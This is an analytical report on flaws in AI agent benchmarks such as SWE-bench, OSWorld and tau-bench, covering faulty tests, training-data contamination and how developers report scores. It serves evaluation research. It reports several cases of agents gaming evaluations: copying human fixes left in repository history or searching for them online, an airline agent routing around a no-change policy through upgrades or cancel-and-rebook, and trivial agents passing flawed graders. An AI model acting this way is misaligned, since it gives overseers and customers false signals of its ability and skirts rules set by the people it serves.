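An early warning came the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, when a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The audit found that lax tests were very common. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people with an invitation register without an e-mail address, but the tests always supplied one. The author guessed that the benchmark included any code change that touched a test file, even when the developers had only adapted old tests to a new format.

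The post also describes a task that a model could pass only with incorrect code. In a program called flipt, developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix, so correct code fails. A commenter who had audited the full set said that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and that the maintainers had not replied when he reported it.

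Scale AI had removed several outdated tests from *SWE-Bench Pro* on 9 February 2026, including some that required the year to be 2025, according to the news log on the benchmark's repository page. The company does not seem to have answered OpenAI's findings in detail. The high scores on the revised SWE-Bench Pro V2 are what one would expect if faulty tasks had been lowering models' scores, though newer models may explain part of the rise.

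The start-up Datacurve measured how often individual verdicts were wrong, rather than how many tasks were broken. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (May 2026), Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests had accepted wrong work in 8.5% of cases and rejected correct work in 24%. These appear to be shares of all attempts, because they add up to the error rate of about 32% that Datacurve reported. If so, the models' average score should have been about 15 points higher.

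Datacurve published this audit to introduce its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. The sample of 30 tasks is small, and a language model can also misjudge a patch. Still, OpenAI, Datacurve and the LessWrong commenter used different methods and all found many tasks or verdicts that were unfair to correct solutions. They agree much less on how common lax tests are.

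### Scores above the ceiling

Models can pass some of the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved only the other 418 would score 83.6%, and scores published since February 2026 are well above that. The best published score that month was 80.9%, only about 14 tasks below 83.6%, which would help to explain why progress had slowed if the flawed tasks were impossible to pass. Scores on SWE-bench Pro have also risen well above the equivalent limit for that benchmark.

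The table shows the fewest flawed tasks a model could have passed to reach its reported score, assuming it solved every sound task. A model that missed some sound tasks must have passed more flawed ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks treated as impossible | Ceiling | Reported score | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 82 | 83.6% | 93.9% (Claude Fable 5) | 51 |
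| SWE-bench Verified | 82 | 83.6% | 97.0% (Claude Opus 5) | 67 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 200, from the agents' review | 72.6% | 80.3% (Claude Fable 5) | 56 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 249, from the engineers' review | 65.9% | 80.3% (Claude Fable 5) | 105 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 170, agents' review without low-coverage tasks | 76.7% | 80.3% (Claude Fable 5) | 26 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 180, engineers' review without low-coverage tasks | 75.4% | 80.3% (Claude Fable 5) | 36 |

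Lax tests explain part of the excess on SWE-bench Pro. They make a task easier to pass, so those tasks shouldn't be counted as impossible. The last two rows leave them out, which shrinks the excess by more than half, but some of it remains. Lax tests are unlikely to explain the excess on Verified, because OpenAI's main categories there were strict tests and missing requirements.

Some flawed tasks may also be solvable. OpenAI concedes that some models might create get_annotation without being told to. A model that follows a project's naming habits closely will sometimes pick the same name as the project's developers, and one that reads the surrounding code may find related bugs and fix those too. These are real but narrow skills. The reviewers may also have been too harsh on some tasks, since a test that rejects many correct solutions can still accept the most obvious one.

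The less flattering explanation is that the model may have had access to the human fix, either from its training data, which OpenAI tested for separately, or from the copy of the project's history that SWE-bench Pro left in the test environment. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from that history.

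A score above the ceiling does not prove cheating, because the arithmetic is consistent with each of these explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the attempts on the flawed tasks and see how the model came up with the unstated detail. But scores above the ceiling can make a ranking less useful to buyers. Once two models are both above 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a gap between them may show which one is better at satisfying unfair tests.

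### OSWorld's errors and moving tasks

Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, or roughly 36 of the 361, and considers this a normal rate for an AI benchmark. Some of the faulty grading scripts reject correct work, while others accept bad work. One task asks for cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script accepts only a search with both times set to noon, which the user never requested. Another task asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit" on a spreadsheet. The script checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

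Some tasks have a wrong answer in the key. In one, the agent must fill gaps in a price table and find the middle value. The answer in the key is 24.93, but Epoch calculated 25.27. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that Epoch could not identify. In a third, the user asks what to do about a browser that keeps opening an unwanted website, and an agent fails if it answers the question without changing any settings.

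Tasks that depend on live websites, about a tenth of the set, can break even if the benchmark doesn't change. One task is to search for a cheap New York hotel on TripAdvisor. Its script looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible. Before OSWorld's revision in July 2025, Zhu and colleagues checked the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and found that changes to websites had broken 13. They calculated that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in that section. Across all 369 tasks, 13 broken ones can lower an agent's score by at most 3.5 points.

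The maintainers have worked hard to fix such faults, but every fix makes old and new scores harder to compare. A repair that makes an impossible task possible raises scores even though no model has improved. The July 2025 revision changed most of the instructions and grading scripts, and the maintainers had changed about another 10% of the instructions by the time of Epoch's review. Results from after July 2025, such as those in the maintainers' workbook, are easier to compare with each other, but they are still not perfectly comparable.

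The human baseline of 72.4% has the same problem. The students attempted the original tasks, and Epoch assumes that some of their failures were due to faults the maintainers have since fixed. People would probably do better on the current version, so a model that scores 75% on it may not have outperformed them.

### tau-bench and the agent that does nothing

In tau-bench, some customers ask for things that the company's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that never does or says anything also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks that an agent running GPT-4o had passed.

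Some newer models have also scored lower than the silent agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that, on the same 50 airline tasks with its general-purpose scaffold, GPT-5 scored 30% and o3 scored 20%, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%. GPT-5 would still be more useful to an airline than a silent agent. It presumably completed some bookings that the silent agent could not, but lost points by acting when it should have refused.

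Subtracting the 38% from every model's score would also be wrong, because a good agent that looks up the booking, applies the policy and explains the refusal has earned its point. But the database comparison gives the same point to an agent that crashed on the first message. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that the successor, τ²-bench, still has many tasks where the right response is to refuse, and that these are the tasks on which grading by outcome and grading by behaviour disagree.

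Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent can pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks by sending the customer the entire database. In these tasks, the grader searches the agent's messages for a piece of text from the database, and the full database contains that text.

The airline tasks also contain plain mistakes that count against good agents. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 original tasks. Some of the rest have answer keys that list the wrong passenger details or require the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it. Some tasks refer to dates that have already passed, which makes the requested booking impossible.

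Such mistakes most distort pass^k, the reliability measure that tau-bench introduced. If a task is ambiguous and a good agent guesses the intended meaning four times out of five, its pass@1 on that task is 80%, but its chance of passing five times in a row is only about one in three. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reviewed records of airline conversations and concluded that errors and ambiguities had lowered leading agents' measured pass^5 to nearly 50% below its true value. They also found kinds of failure that did not show up in the scores and would probably be disastrous with real customers.

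When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, it corrected the airline tasks of τ²-bench and sent the corrections to the benchmark's developers. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%, so the newer and larger model seemed no better. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%. The older Opus 4.1 rose from 63% to 77.9%, moving from seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 to slightly ahead.

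Part of the correction concerns the policy loopholes that Opus 4.5 had found. The airline does not allow changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader counts a refusal as the correct response. But the policy lets passengers upgrade to a higher cabin class, where bookings can be changed, so Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. In other conversations it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a change.

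Whether the grader was wrong to fail these solutions is debatable. They followed the wording of the policy and gave the customers what they needed. But Anthropic says the policy was meant to prevent this result, and an airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that they can't be changed might well agree with the failing grade. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every route to a change, the model stopped looking for one. The company advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

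## Have the models already seen the answers?

The answer to almost every SWE-bench task was on the internet before the task existed. The tasks come from fixes that developers had already merged, so anyone who downloads a current copy of Django or sympy downloads the solutions too. A model may have seen a fix in its training data, which researchers call contamination, or it may find the fix during the test because the environment gives it access to the fix. Cleaning up the environment solves only the second problem.

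Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly, because most developers keep their training data secret. StarCoder, an open coding model, is an exception. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a search of StarCoder's training data in which Zhou and colleagues found material from 10.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. For closed models, researchers have to prompt the model and infer from its output what its training data contained.

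### OpenAI's memory test

For its February 2026 announcement, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its questions, the other model's instructions and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much.

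In the most convincing published example, GPT-5 gave Gemini only a task ID, django-11099. Gemini replied with the issue, a username check that wrongly accepts a line break at the end, and a patch with the right file, line numbers and new pattern, details it could not have worked out from the ID.

GPT-5.2 received part of an issue title about Django's login code and produced the condition that the developers had added, which stops the login if the username or password is missing. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch. But in the published transcript, GPT-5.2 puts the condition a few lines too early, before the code that looks for a username under another name, so its patch would lock out anyone who logs in to a site with an e-mail address. GPT-5.2 had memorized the key line of the fix, but its version would probably have failed the regression tests.

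Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the file, function, comment and four lines of code that developers had changed in astropy, an astronomy library. But the fix deleted those lines, so they were also in copies of astropy from before the fix, and GPT-5's question had already mentioned what the fix was meant to stop. The example is good evidence that Claude had memorised some of astropy's source code, but weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

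OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it anyway. Its reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, and a guess that the code in the task was slightly older. OpenAI traces that fact to Django's release notes. Removing copies of SWE-bench from the training data would not have prevented this, because the release notes would have remained, and developers have good reason to train coding models on them.

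The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of them GPT-5.2 solved from memory. It published only examples from its questioning, without a contamination rate for any model. The examples show that all three companies' models had seen some of the material, but not how many tasks each model remembered or which company's scores had benefited most.

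### Finding the faulty file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) used a test that does produce a rate. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing, without showing them the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. For issues from pandas and PyTorch, two popular projects outside SWE-bench, the best score was 53%.

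Some issues mention the file or contain a line of code that identifies it, so Liang and colleagues also calculated the results without those issues.

| Source of the issues | o3, all issues | o3, no file clue | Claude Opus 4, all issues | Claude Opus 4, no file clue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 73% | 66% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% | 71% | 65% |
| Newer issues from three SWE-bench projects | 59% | 50% | 56% | 47% |
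| pandas and PyTorch | 52% | 46% | 53% | 44% |

The newer issues come from Django, sympy and scikit-learn, and date from after SWE-bench was created. o3 still named the right file for 59% of them, so much of its success on Verified probably came from knowing these projects well. The remaining 17-point difference may come from having seen the particular issues in Verified. That estimate could be too low, since some of the newer issues may also have been in o3's training data, or too high, if the right file was harder to identify for the newer issues.

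Naming the right file also doesn't show that a model has memorised the fix. In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions the developers had changed, asked the models to write them again, and measured the share of five-token sequences in each answer that also appeared in the developers' code. For Claude Opus 4, the share was 35.0% on Verified and 18.3% on newer issues from the same projects, which suggests it had memorised some solutions. For o3-mini, the share on Verified was only 3.6%, although it had named the right file 68% of the time.

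Prathifkumar and colleagues found a much wider gap when they tested whether a model could identify the files to change. From the issue text alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named every file in the fix for 63.2% of the Verified tasks. It did the same for 12% of 500 issues from five other Python projects and 8% of 50 tasks from the September 2025 set of SWE-rebench, a collection of recent GitHub issues. Requiring every file probably exaggerates the gap, because the fixes outside Verified seem to involve more files. The gap was much smaller for naming at least one correct file, which Claude did for 71% of the Verified tasks and 44.6% of the issues from the other projects.

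The gap shrank again when the model could see the names of the project's files. It named at least one correct file for 82.4% of the Verified tasks and 81.7% of SWE-rebench's tasks from January 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the January tasks than on Verified. Both models still did better on Verified than on the other two sets. An agent in a normal SWE-bench run can list and search the files, so remembering where a bug is may save it time without determining whether it succeeds.

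### What happens when the code is disguised?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much familiarity matters in complete runs. They first had experts reveal each issue to a model piece by piece and check its replies for details it hadn't been given. Each model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the Verified tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled actual patch content, changed lines or test details.

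The researchers then disguised the projects. Their software replaced the names of files, classes and functions with invented ones, so Django's QuerySet might appear as LedgerSuite. It also translated the agent's commands back into the real names. The researchers reworded the issues, reordered functions and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. All the models ran in mini-SWE-agent.

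| Model | Tasks | Original code | Disguised code | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 Verified tasks with the strongest signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 new SWE-rebench tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |

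Chen and colleagues tested each change separately on three models. New names lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most two. The agents also had to search more. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

Disguising the names might have made the tasks harder even for a model that had never seen Django, because good names help anyone who reads code and LedgerSuite is a poor name for a set of database queries. Chen and colleagues included the new tasks to rule this out, and GPT-5.4-mini's score on them did not change. But the model solved only about 19 of the 110. If its score had fallen in the same proportion as on Verified, it would have lost four or five tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small.

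The disguise removes useful knowledge along with remembered answers. A programmer who has worked on Django for years knows where things are in the code, and a company that uses Django would want its coding agent to know too. The losses in the table are therefore better read as the combined value of knowing the project and its past bugs than as the value of remembering solutions alone.

### How many points is a remembered fix worth?

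A remembered fix raises a model's score only if the model would have failed the task without it. Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 18% of the tasks. If it could have solved 70% of those by itself, memory can add at most 5.4 points (30% of 18%), but if it could have solved only 40%, memory can add up to 10.8. So contamination inflates a weak model's score more than a strong one's, provided they remember the same amount. The losses that Chen and colleagues measured are of a similar size, and DeepSeek's model, the strongest, lost the least. This agreement could easily be a coincidence, because there were so few models and the disguise removes more than memories.

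Models also fail tasks they partly remember. GPT-5.1 showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the Verified tasks but solved only 44.6%. So on at least a fifth of the benchmark, it remembered something specific and still failed. In many of these cases, it may have remembered only the file.

Recall probably helps most on the faulty tasks, where the tests check for something the description leaves out. A model that has never seen edit_only has little chance of passing django-14725, however well it programs. For an ordinary bug with one natural fix, a model that remembers the fix and a model that works it out may submit the same patch and get the same score.

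### Do scores fall on new tasks?

Another way to avoid contamination is to test models on issues that are newer than their training data. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live both collect such issues continually. If a model scores high on Verified but low on fresh tasks, some of the difference may be due to memorization.

It is hard to say how much memorization raises scores. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.3% on the 110 new SWE-rebench tasks in the same scaffold, a gap of almost 30 points. Disguising the code lowered its Verified score by 11 points. Unless the model could still use most of what it had memorized, most of the gap must have another cause. The new tasks may be harder or come from less familiar projects. They may also have faulty tests more often, because an automated pipeline gathers them, whereas three people screened each Verified task.

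Fresh tasks are more useful for comparing models with each other, since all of them face the same difficulties. According to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*, 1.3 points separated the top six models on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, compared with nearly six points on SWE-rebench. The site takes this as a sign that some models scored well on Verified because they had trained on the answers. That may be right, but scores also move closer together when models approach the highest score a test allows. If SWE-rebench's February set was about as large as March's, which had 110 tasks, six points is only six or seven tasks.

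A better comparison would keep the projects and difficulty the same and vary only the dates of the issues. Liang and colleagues came close with their newer Django and sympy issues, but they tested only whether models could name the file and how closely the models reproduced the changed functions. A full comparison would have agents fix those issues, which would require working tests for each one.

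### Developers' own memorisation checks

Developers can examine their training data and every patch their models write, so they can measure contamination much better than outsiders can. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic attached notes about memorisation to some of their SWE-bench scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes a note beside the SWE-bench Pro score in OpenAI's April launch of GPT-5.5: "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Two months earlier, OpenAI had recommended Pro partly because, when it questioned models, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model recited a complete gold patch.

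Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 within about two weeks of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that its checks had flagged some tasks as possibly memorised, but said that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 held when those tasks were left out. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic did not name the flagged tasks or give the score without them.

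The objection is fair. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 probably share much of their training data, so they may have memorised many of the same tasks. A lead of one over the other is therefore weak evidence of how far both scores are inflated, and no evidence of whether the lead over GPT-5.5 is real. But the blog post goes too far in saying that this lead isn't real, because the footnote doesn't establish that either.

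Anthropic described a more thorough check in the April 2026 system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model being tested had memorised the fix. *Benchmark Contamination*, an outside reader's notes on the card, reports that copied code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, but similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not. Anthropic then removed the suspect tasks for all the models it was comparing, and repeated the calculation with stricter and looser cut-offs.

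Little changed. The page of the notes on capabilities, *Section 6*, reports that the models' pass rates stayed stable as the cut-off moved. Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8%, according to the notes' *Overview*. If most of that 13-point gain had come from copying gold patches, the filter should have removed a good part of it. (Figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's system cards also give 93.9% to Mythos Preview and list Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, so CodingFleet's 93.9% for Fable 5 probably belongs to the earlier model.)

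The check is better at detecting copied text than memorized facts. GPT-5.2 could have taken the name edit_only from its training data and generated the rest of the patch itself, and the result might have looked quite unlike the developers' patch. A model that scores 93.9% must have passed many of the tasks OpenAI judged faulty, and memorized details like this name are one way to do so. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task, which makes this difficult for others to verify.

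Anthropic tested the effect of contamination more directly on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. It confirmed that most of the questions and answers were in its training data, then tested its models on altered versions of the questions. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered versions, so having the answers in its training data does not seem to have helped it. Anthropic could not easily make equally difficult variants of MMMU-Pro, another benchmark that uses images, and left the MMMU-Pro results out of the card. The nearest equivalent for SWE-bench is the test with the disguised repositories, where scores fell.

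### Fixes left in the repository's history

A model can also find the answer without having memorized it. Most software projects use Git, a program that records every change to the code, and the history that comes with a SWE-bench task can include changes made after the issue was reported, including the fix.

In 2025, people who examined agents' attempts found that some SWE-bench environments still contained these later changes and that some agents had discovered them. The benchmark's maintainers called this an ordinary bug. Their code for removing the later history had missed some of it, and they fixed the code. They thought the bug had gone unnoticed partly because only more recent models seemed to exploit it. If so, it did little to raise older models' scores. Epoch AI prevents this in its own runs by deleting the later history and cutting off network access.

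SWE-bench Pro had the same weakness. CAIS found agents taking fixes from the project's history or looking for them online. In its own tests, CAIS gave agents a copy of each project with no past or future changes and blocked access to GitHub. It warned that the standard version of the benchmark might still lack these safeguards and that stronger models might find other ways around them.

VentureBeat reports that in Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each read the stored answer in more than 12% of the attempts reviewed, while most other models ignored it. With 30 tasks and three attempts at each, 12% would be about 11 attempts per model.

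This may not have raised the scores Anthropic published. Even with the history removed, Opus 4.6 scored about three points higher in CAIS's runs than in Anthropic's. Anthropic may have hidden the history in its runs, or Opus 4.6 may have been able to solve most of the tasks whose answers it looked up. But the scaffolds differed, so looking up answers could still have raised Anthropic's scores by a few points.

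Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in June 2026, a month after launching the index. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other benchmarks. It may have scored low because it copied less than its rivals. But the switch replaced every task, including those with unfair tests, so the new ranking doesn't show how much the copying had raised scores.

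The index has since changed its approach. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* says that in the November 2026 version, agents have internet access on FrontierCode tasks but score zero if they look up the original fix. On Terminal-Bench, a judge model reads every passing attempt and fails those that took the answer from outside. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its points. Agents can now read documentation as a programmer would, which a blocked network prevents. However, the score now also depends on the judge model catching every lookup.

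## What do developers report, and what do they leave out?

The table in a release announcement usually has a column for each model and a row for each benchmark, so readers naturally compare the numbers in a row. Whether those numbers are comparable depends on details such as which tasks the developers ran, which scaffold and reasoning effort they used, how many attempts each model made, and who tested the rival models. Developers put these details in footnotes or a separate technical report, or omit them.

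### Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 with a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 77.9% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* points out that Anthropic labelled its chart "n=500", so the scores cover the whole benchmark. Readers can also use the label to estimate a rough error margin: with 500 tasks, a score of 80.9% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Opus 4.5 led OpenAI's Codex Max by three points, or 15 tasks, and Bjarnason and colleagues saw scores on this benchmark vary by at least 2.2 points between identical runs. Opus 4.5 was probably at least as good as Codex Max on these tasks, but the chart can't establish much more.

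Anthropic also reported how the score changed with reasoning effort. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched the best score of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens. At high effort, it scored 4.3 points more than Sonnet with 48% fewer tokens. This is more useful to customers than a single score, because they pay for tokens. But Anthropic's usual figure for Sonnet 4.5 was 77.2%, so a 4.3-point gain would put Opus 4.5 at 81.5%, not the reported 80.9%. The figures probably came from slightly different runs or settings.

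Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.5 had outperformed every person who ever took the company's two-hour hiring test for performance engineers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic added in a footnote that the model had explored several solutions in parallel and picked the best. Without the extra attempts, it tied with the best human candidate.

### Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026

A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares five models on 14 benchmarks. According to the notes under the table, by default each model runs at its highest available effort and the newer Claude models run with their safeguards on. Anthropic refers readers to the system card for the methods. The page itself omits error margins, the number of attempts and the scaffold, and mostly doesn't identify who tested the rival models.

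Some rows depart from the default rules. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at "xhigh" effort, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium effort. Anthropic marks both settings, but readers can't tell how much of the eight-point gap Carbon would close with more effort. The difference in settings may have an innocent reason, such as a public leaderboard that had tested Carbon only at medium. In the row for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, each company's models were given different tasks, so the 76.3% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and the 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber shouldn't be compared, although they appear side by side.

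The safeguards rule also affects what a score measures. When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model answers it, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains, so a score for Fable may include answers from Opus. The effect can be small. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, for example, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 75.3%.

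Anthropic did include unfavorable results for its new model, Fable 5.2. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% on the grading rubric but trails it by 1785 to 1800 on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons.

The wording of a gain can also change how large it seems. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 on CVE Rediscovery, its internal test in which models look for 1,829 known software flaws. The scores were 89.6% and 81.3%, so the gain was 8.3 percentage points, or about 152 flaws. More importantly, Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions a footnote in which Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are roughly level on its other tests of this ability.

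### The 23 missing tasks in GPT-5's score

OpenAI ran GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI cites this as an example of developers' fairly common practice of leaving out tasks that don't run reliably on their own machines. A test may need internet access, for instance, or an old version of a project may not work with the other software the task specifies.

The best published score at about the time of GPT-5's release in August 2025 was 74.9%. A model with that score on 477 tasks has solved about 357 of them. Its score on the full benchmark would be 71.5% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.1% if it solved them all. The omission therefore leaves a range of 4.6 points, which is wider than Opus 4.5's lead over Codex Max.

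The real effect is probably much smaller, since a task that breaks on a company's servers isn't necessarily hard. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own runs and found that dropping them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one run on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16. OpenAI's 23 tasks may be different, though.

Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for later releases it fixed the other 11 and ran the full set. A developer that can't run every task could add one line giving a second score that counts the missing tasks as failures.

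### When a model refuses the task

Omitted tasks also affected OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. The leaderboard had left out nine of Fable's 122 tasks because a fallback model had taken over during them. According to IBTimes UK, the comparison gave partial credit and used Astra's xhigh setting and Fable's maximum setting.

The missing tasks can't reverse GPT-6.2 Astra's 5.5-point lead over Fable. OpenAI also said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 59.3% in September. If all these figures use the same measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable about 59%. Full marks on the nine missing tasks would raise Fable's score to about 62%, still behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and zero marks would lower it to about 55%.

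It is hard to say which treatment is fairest. If the leaderboard had counted the nine tasks, it would have credited Fable with another model's work. But leaving them out may make Fable look more useful than it is, because customers with similar tasks will also get the other model's work.

OpenAI dealt with the same problem in three ways in its September table for GPT-6 Astra. It left Fable out of three science benchmarks because Fable refuses most of the questions. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, it used Claude Opus 5's answers to the questions Fable 5.1 refused. On two other benchmarks, it used scores from Mythos. All three choices are defensible and OpenAI discloses them, but readers who skip the footnotes may assume that every score in the "Claude Fable" column is for the product they can buy.

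### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

The September announcement reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. The best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark is 20.6%. Much of this difference could come from the scoring rule.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 computer tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, the grader checks an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints per task. The full-completion score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. The 20.6% is a full-completion score, and OpenAI's 72.6% is a partial score.

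Suppose each task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints. An agent that completes seven of ten tasks and passes no checkpoints in the other three scores 70% under both partial-credit and full-completion scoring. An agent that passes 26 of the 27 checkpoints in every task scores 96% with partial credit but zero when only full completion counts.

A partial score of 72.6% is therefore compatible with any full-completion score from zero to 72.6%. An agent that completes 20.6% of the tasks could have a partial score anywhere from 20.6% to about 97%, so the two published figures don't show which agent did better. They also cover different tasks, because OpenAI used a revised subset from August 2026 that works without internet access.

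Partial credit can separate an agent that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress, even when few agents finish any task. A customer may also be happy to finish a job that is 90% done. But if the customer doesn't know which tenth is wrong, checking the work could take nearly as long as doing it. Epoch AI charts full completion and keeps the partial scores in its downloadable data.

Anthropic also reports partial credit on the offline tasks, so the two companies' scores are closer to each other than either is to the paper's. But Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading for its Fable 5.1 system card, while OpenAI used official settings for Claude. OpenAI's 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 comes from a run by the benchmark's creators.

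### Effort, prompts and limits for GPT-6 Astra

In its September table, OpenAI reported each model's maximum score "at any effort". This shows what a model can do at its best setting, which a customer may not know in advance. Picking the maximum also biases the score slightly upward, as choosing the best of several checkpoints does. Anthropic's rule of using the highest effort avoids this bias, except where Anthropic chose a different setting.

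On FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and write "clean, mergeable code". FrontierCode grades whether maintainers would accept a code change, so these instructions resemble advice on how to pass. OpenAI says that it didn't optimise them for the benchmark and that Astra gets similar instructions in Codex, its coding product. The score is therefore a fair guide to Astra in Codex, but less so to the model alone. Even with these instructions, Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 53.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 53.4%.

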